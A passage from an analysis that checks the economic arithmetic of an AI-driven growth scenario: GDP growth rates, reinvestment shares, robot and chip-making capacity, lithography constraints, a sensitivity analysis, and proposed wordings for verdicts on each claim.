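| 2035 | AI outperforms top human experts at everything | Neither (a milestone) | – |
| 2030s | World GDP multiplies by about 200 | Growth of a flow | 0.53 on average |

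The chip row takes one extra step, which is to calculate the share of capacity built in the last two years. If capacity grows at a continuous annual rate g and nothing is retired, that share is 1 − e^(−2g). It is 90% when capacity has grown tenfold in two years.

The GDP figures are consistent. Growth of 85% in both 2032 and 2033, followed by six doublings, multiplies GDP by 219, close to the 200-fold growth in a footnote that a reader quotes under the announcement. Taken literally, the footnote's wording, "200x orders of magnitude", would require about 66 doublings a year, so the reader was right to suspect a typo.

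The dividend is harder to reconcile with the scenario's other numbers. If American output is $40 trillion in 2031 and grows by 85%, 85%, 100% and 100% over the next four years, it reaches about $550 trillion in 2035. Dean's figure for the dividend that year is $1 million per adult, which the government pays from 70% of its revenue from selling permits to make robots and chips. With 270 million adults, the dividend costs $270 trillion, so the permits have to bring in $386 trillion, or about 70% of American output. Dean expects permits to absorb a very large fraction of the economy, so these numbers are just about compatible.

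Alexander's $1.6 million is not. At the same 70%, the permits would have to bring in $617 trillion, more than the country produces. The two dividend figures may use different price adjustments, since land becomes much dearer in the scenario while almost everything else becomes cheaper. (Dean also divides the permits 35% to the United States, 25% to China and 45% to everyone else, which adds up to 105% and is presumably a slip of the tongue.)

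### What growth of 85% a year requires

Growth of 85% a year means g = ln(1.85) ≈ 0.62 and a doubling time of 1.13 years. The obvious comparison is with Binder's rates for a fully automated economy with today's production methods and construction lags.

| Machines run | All output reinvested | People consume what a standard saving model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Around the clock, with normal stops ("emergency") | 0.59 (80% a year) | 0.32 (38%) |
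| Every hour of the week | 0.95 (159%) | 0.57 (77%) |

The scenario's rate of 0.62 is slightly higher than an economy could reach in an emergency if nobody consumed anything, and nearly twice the rate with consumption. If machines ran nonstop, even the rate with consumption would be close to 0.62.

How much would people have to reinvest? If they reinvest a share r of output, the delay equation becomes g = r a e^(−gτ). Dividing this by the same equation with everything reinvested, where growth is G, gives

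r = (g/G) e^(τ(g − G)).

The lags behind the rates above act like a τ of about 0.3 years on the whole economy.

| Growth rate with everything reinvested (G) | Share to reinvest for 85% growth | Share for a yearly doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 (emergency) | Over 100% | Over 100% |
| 0.77 (halfway between the two) | 76% | 88% |
| 0.95 (every hour) | 59% | 68% |
| 1.1 (better methods, top of the defensible range) | 48% | 56% |
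| 1.5 (better methods, speculative) | 31% | 36% |

Americans invest about 18% of GDP, and the war planners of 1942 thought a little under half was possible. So the scenario needs either saving well above wartime levels or production methods better than today's.

High saving may be more plausible than it sounds. Dean expects interest rates to follow the growth of the economy, so a dollar saved would become nearly two dollars a year later. Someone with $1 million a year could also save a third of it and live very well. But the growth depends on people saving some of the dividend, which takes half of American output in 2035 in the calculation above. If people spent all of it, no more than half of output would be left to reinvest, and the economy could double yearly only with a G of about 1.2.

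Some of the growth might also not be physical. Suppose AI services replace the cognitive work that makes up a third of the economy, and their output grows 2.5-fold a year along with computing power. The other two thirds then have to grow by only 59% a year for GDP to grow by 85%. This helps less over time, because cheap services take a smaller share of spending. Once their share falls to a tenth, everything else has to grow by 79% a year.

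Two other features of the scenario raise the required rate. In the mid-2030s, about 15% of output still needs people, in jobs such as teaching, the priesthood and AI safety research. If that part doesn't grow, the rest has to grow by 106% a year. According to Astral Codex Ten, the governments also confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones. If the zones produce half of all output and the economy outside them grows by 3%, the zones have to grow by 167% a year, a g of 0.98, which is more than the highest rate for today's methods.

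### A cap that has to bind

The governments in the scenario cap growth because unequal growth is dangerous. In Alexander's example, the United States grows by 150% a year and China by 100%. If the two economies started equal, the American one would be about nine times as large as China's after ten years. Kokotajlo says the cap is not one of the plan's core principles, but it funds the dividend, which makes the plan unexpectedly dependent on fast growth.

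A permit is worth the difference between what a robot can earn and what it costs to make. If industry can't build as many robots as the cap allows, nobody has to bid for permits, so their price falls to zero and there is no revenue to share. At a growth rate of 0.57, the economy never reaches a cap of 0.69. Robots and chips could still reach it early on, because they are a small part of output and can grow faster than the rest for a while, as Dean expects them to at first. But in the long run they need mines and power plants that grow as fast as they do.

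The authors avoid this problem by expecting very fast growth without the cap. Larsen considers the fast end of the range, a doubling every month, very plausible. Even with a construction lag of only three months, industry would have to produce 67 times the value of its own capital each year to double monthly. Forethought puts the figure for American manufacturing at 0.48. The slow end of the range, a doubling every 12 months, is close to what today's methods allow, but at that rate the permits would be worth little.

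### When growth could reach that speed

The start date matters as much as the rate because the first doublings are slow. In *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, with machines running around the clock and no construction lags, energy output takes 2.4 years to double and another 1.4 years to double again. Only the third doubling, which begins 3.8 years after full automation, is as fast as the scenario's 1.13-year doubling. For that third doubling to begin at the end of 2032, full automation has to arrive around the beginning of 2029.

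The simpler model, in which an automated industry grows beside the ordinary economy, gives nearly the same date. If that industry grows at a rate of 0.95 a year and also receives 13% of ordinary GDP, the first year in which total output grows by 85% begins 3.4 years after the start.

In the scenario, robots become able to run the whole supply chain in the early 2030s. If that means the start of 2031, the simpler model puts the first year of 85% growth between spring 2034 and spring 2035, nearly two years late. To reach that growth by mid-2033, the automated industry would have to grow at a continuous rate of about 1.55 a year, doubling every five and a half months. That rate is around the middle of the range that Binder's series presents as possible with better methods, but well above the part with good support.

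Dean expects spending on datacentres to exceed the American military budget in about 2027, so the industries that make machines, chips and power equipment will already have grown by 2031, which would narrow the gap. But the scenario's AI doesn't outperform top experts at everything until 2035, two years after growth reaches 85%. The two dates are compatible, because running a mine doesn't take the best expert in every field, but in 2033 people would still have to do some of the work assigned to machines in the growth rates above.

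### Robots, chips and electricity

Kokotajlo bases his argument for the growth rate on the population of AI workers and robots, which grows as fast as factories can make chips and robots, perhaps doubling once or twice a year. At first they are too few to matter much, but once they outnumber human workers, the whole economy grows about as fast as their population does.

For physical work, that would happen too late. Suppose half of the world's 3.6 billion workers do physical jobs, one robot replaces four of them, and there are 10 million robots at the end of 2030. Replacing all these workers would take 450 million robots. The number of robots would reach that level in autumn 2033 if it doubled twice a year, and in mid-2036 if it doubled once a year. By the earlier date, factories would be making about 700 million robots a year. If these were humanoids of the kind Denain and Rivière studied,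 making them would take over 1,400 times as many planetary reducers as the world makes today.

The argument also leaves out every input except labour, so it holds only if mines and power plants keep pace with the robots.

Growth of 85% needs far fewer robots. Binder's model of the United States has 20 million in its fourth year. Since the American economy is about a quarter of the world's, a worldwide version would need about 80 million, and factories would have to make 65 million a year to keep the number growing at 0.62. Denain and Rivière consider production of 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible at the end of 2030. If production then doubles every year, it reaches 65 million between autumn 2033 and autumn 2034. The robot numbers are therefore on time or up to a year late, provided that demand jumps at the end of 2027, years before robots can run their own supply chain.

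The near-term claim about chips is easy to accept. Larsen assumes by default that the world's computing power doubles or triples every year, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

The later claim, that 90% of chip-making capacity is new within two years, is much harder to meet. If there are 700 EUV lithography machines in 2030, a tenfold expansion in two years takes 6,300 more, or 3,150 a year, while the forecast for 2030 is about 100 a year. Better chips would reduce the number of machines needed. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom doubled the computing power of its shipments of Google's AI chips between the second and third quarters of 2026 by shipping better chips and only 65% more of them. With the same mix of more and better chips, the expansion would still take about 1,500 machines a year.

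Dean himself describes the supply of these machines as very inelastic. AI might invent a way to make good chips without them, but AI 2040: Plan A treats a quick breakthrough of this kind as undesirable. Dean lists it among the dangers the treaty has to guard against, because a country could then make chips in secret. The scenario would have to explain how the chip industry grows tenfold while governments hold back the invention most likely to make that growth possible.

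Electricity is a smaller worry in 2033 than later. At the scenario's growth rate, solar panels that take a year to generate the energy used to make them would use 62% of their output to build more panels, or 84% to build panels with a day of battery storage. Other power plants could supply that energy for the first few doublings. Dean says Chinese solar production is doubling about every two years. But worldwide additions of solar capacity rose by only 12% in 2025, so the solar industry would have to grow much faster.

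### Changing three inputs

A sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time, over the range the checker considers possible, and records how much the result changes. The base case below assumes full automation at the beginning of 2031, a half-year construction lag on everything, and an economy that reinvests half its output and runs machines around the clock. The dates come from the first-doubling times in *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, and the growth rates come from the delay equation with *a* = 0.79.

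| Input | Changed to | Energy output has doubled by | Growth after the build-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base case) | – | Spring 2035 | 40% a year |
| Full automation | 2029 | Spring 2033 | 40% |
| Full automation | 2033 | Spring 2037 | 40% |
| Construction lag | None | Summer 2033 | 48% |
| Construction lag | 1 year | Autumn 2036 | 34% |
| Share reinvested | Everything | Early 2035 | 80% |
| Share reinvested | 30% | Spring 2036 | 24% |

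The timing of the first doubling depends most on the date of full automation, which shifts it by four years across its range. The lag shifts it by just over three years and reinvestment by just over one. The growth rate afterwards depends most on reinvestment, which changes it by 56 percentage points. The lag changes it by 14 points, and the date of automation doesn't affect it.

Reinvestment is the least important input in one of these columns and the most important in the other, so reporting only one column would be misleading. The claim of 85% growth in 2032–33 specifies both a rate and a date, so it depends on both columns. No single change in the table is enough to satisfy it, but the three favourable changes together are. With automation in 2029, no lag and everything reinvested, energy output has quadrupled by late 2032 and then doubles in 1.1 years.

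The ranking also depends on the width of each range. A range of two years either way is narrow for the date of automation. Larsen gives a 10 to 20% chance that AI surpasses people at everything in 2027, considers 2030 about as likely as not, and doesn't rule out the 2040s. With a range that wide, the date of automation would affect the first doubling far more than anything else in the table.

### The argument over bottlenecks

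In the online discussion of the scenario, a reader asked whether its growth rests on several unstated assumptions that depend on one another. Investment in AI would have to continue without a crash. Computing growth would have to avoid years of delay from grid connections, power plants, memory chips, chip packaging and chip-making equipment. Robots would have to become reliable enough to build and run power plants, mines and factories without requiring a breakthrough whose timing nobody can predict. The reader also suspected that the scenario was circular, with robots building the infrastructure for the computing that makes the robots possible, and asked how much the scenario would change if one of these assumptions failed.

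Kokotajlo replied that the scenario is bottlenecked by those things, but that, as the team understands it, the bottlenecks aren't severe enough to prevent such growth. He thought a collapse in AI funding was possible but unlikely, because the companies are close to automating their own research and much other office work. He added that anyone who accepts that AI research is nearly automated should also expect robots that can build power plants and mines fairly soon.

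As the table above shows, a two-year fall in investment, or a two-year wait between AI that can do office work and robots that can do everything else, would delay full automation and the first doubling by about two years but wouldn't change the growth that follows. A lasting shortage of chips or energy is more serious because it lowers the growth rate. The circular dependence between robots and chips is less of a problem than it looks, since the first robots can use chips that the ordinary industry is already on course to make.

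Kokotajlo is right that a model can include a bottleneck and still produce fast growth, as Binder's calculation does with mines and construction times. But whether a bottleneck slows growth depends on the numbers, so his side needs to show the headroom, growth rate and lead time the model assumes for each input the reader named. Lithography would be the most useful input to start with, because the gap between its forecast and the requirement is at least fifteenfold.

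Readers who doubt the scenario also need evidence, because a list of inputs that could run short doesn't establish that any of them will. To object convincingly, they would have to show that demand for one input would overtake supply before 2033, even if supply grew as fast as the fastest-growing comparable industry.

The claim about robots is the weakest part of Kokotajlo's reply. Another commenter, who had worked in industrial plants, objected that even a basic job like folding sheet metal is brutally difficult for machine learning and that many simple factory tasks need a specialist. AI research happens almost entirely on computers, where a program can try something thousands of times an hour, while a press that folds metal gives much slower feedback. But automated AI researchers running around the clock could also work on robots. This disagreement will be easier to settle than most. When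 Kokotajlo spoke to 80,000 Hours, his median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. If robots still need a person beside them at most factory jobs two or three years after AI research is fully automated, then AI research and factory work aren't automated together, and the start date has to move.

### Wording the verdict

It is better to judge each claim separately, because a single verdict on the whole scenario would hide most of what the check found. Each verdict should use one of three wordings: consistent with known methods, consistent only with a named extra assumption, or inconsistent with the scenario's own numbers.

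| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Computing power doubles or triples every year before the robot boom | Consistent with known methods. It continues the growth since 2024. |
| The economy doubles yearly once industry has the right mix | Consistent only if machines run every hour of the week and people reinvest about two thirds of output, or if production methods improve. |
| GDP grows by 85% a year in 2032–33 | Consistent only if full automation arrives by about the beginning of 2029, or if automated industry can double every five to six months from 2031. |
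| Chip-making capacity grows tenfold in two years | Consistent only if lithography makers raise output at least fifteenfold or AI finds a way to do without their machines. |
| The dividend reaches $1.6 million per person in 2035 | Inconsistent with the scenario's growth rates and the 70% payout, unless the dividend and GDP use different price adjustments. |

The first wording is weaker than it sounds, because a claim can be consistent with known methods and still be unlikely. For example, governments may never sign the treaty, or investors may stop paying for chips.

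For the second, the assumption has to be specific enough to test, as in "consistent if full automation arrives by 2029." "Consistent if AI is good at logistics" is too vague because it would fit almost any claim. If a claim needs several assumptions, the verdict should list them all.

The third wording is the strongest because it doesn't depend on anyone's view of AI or industry, but it shows only that at least one number is wrong. The easiest fix here is to lower the dividend to Dean's $1 million, which leaves the growth rates unchanged.
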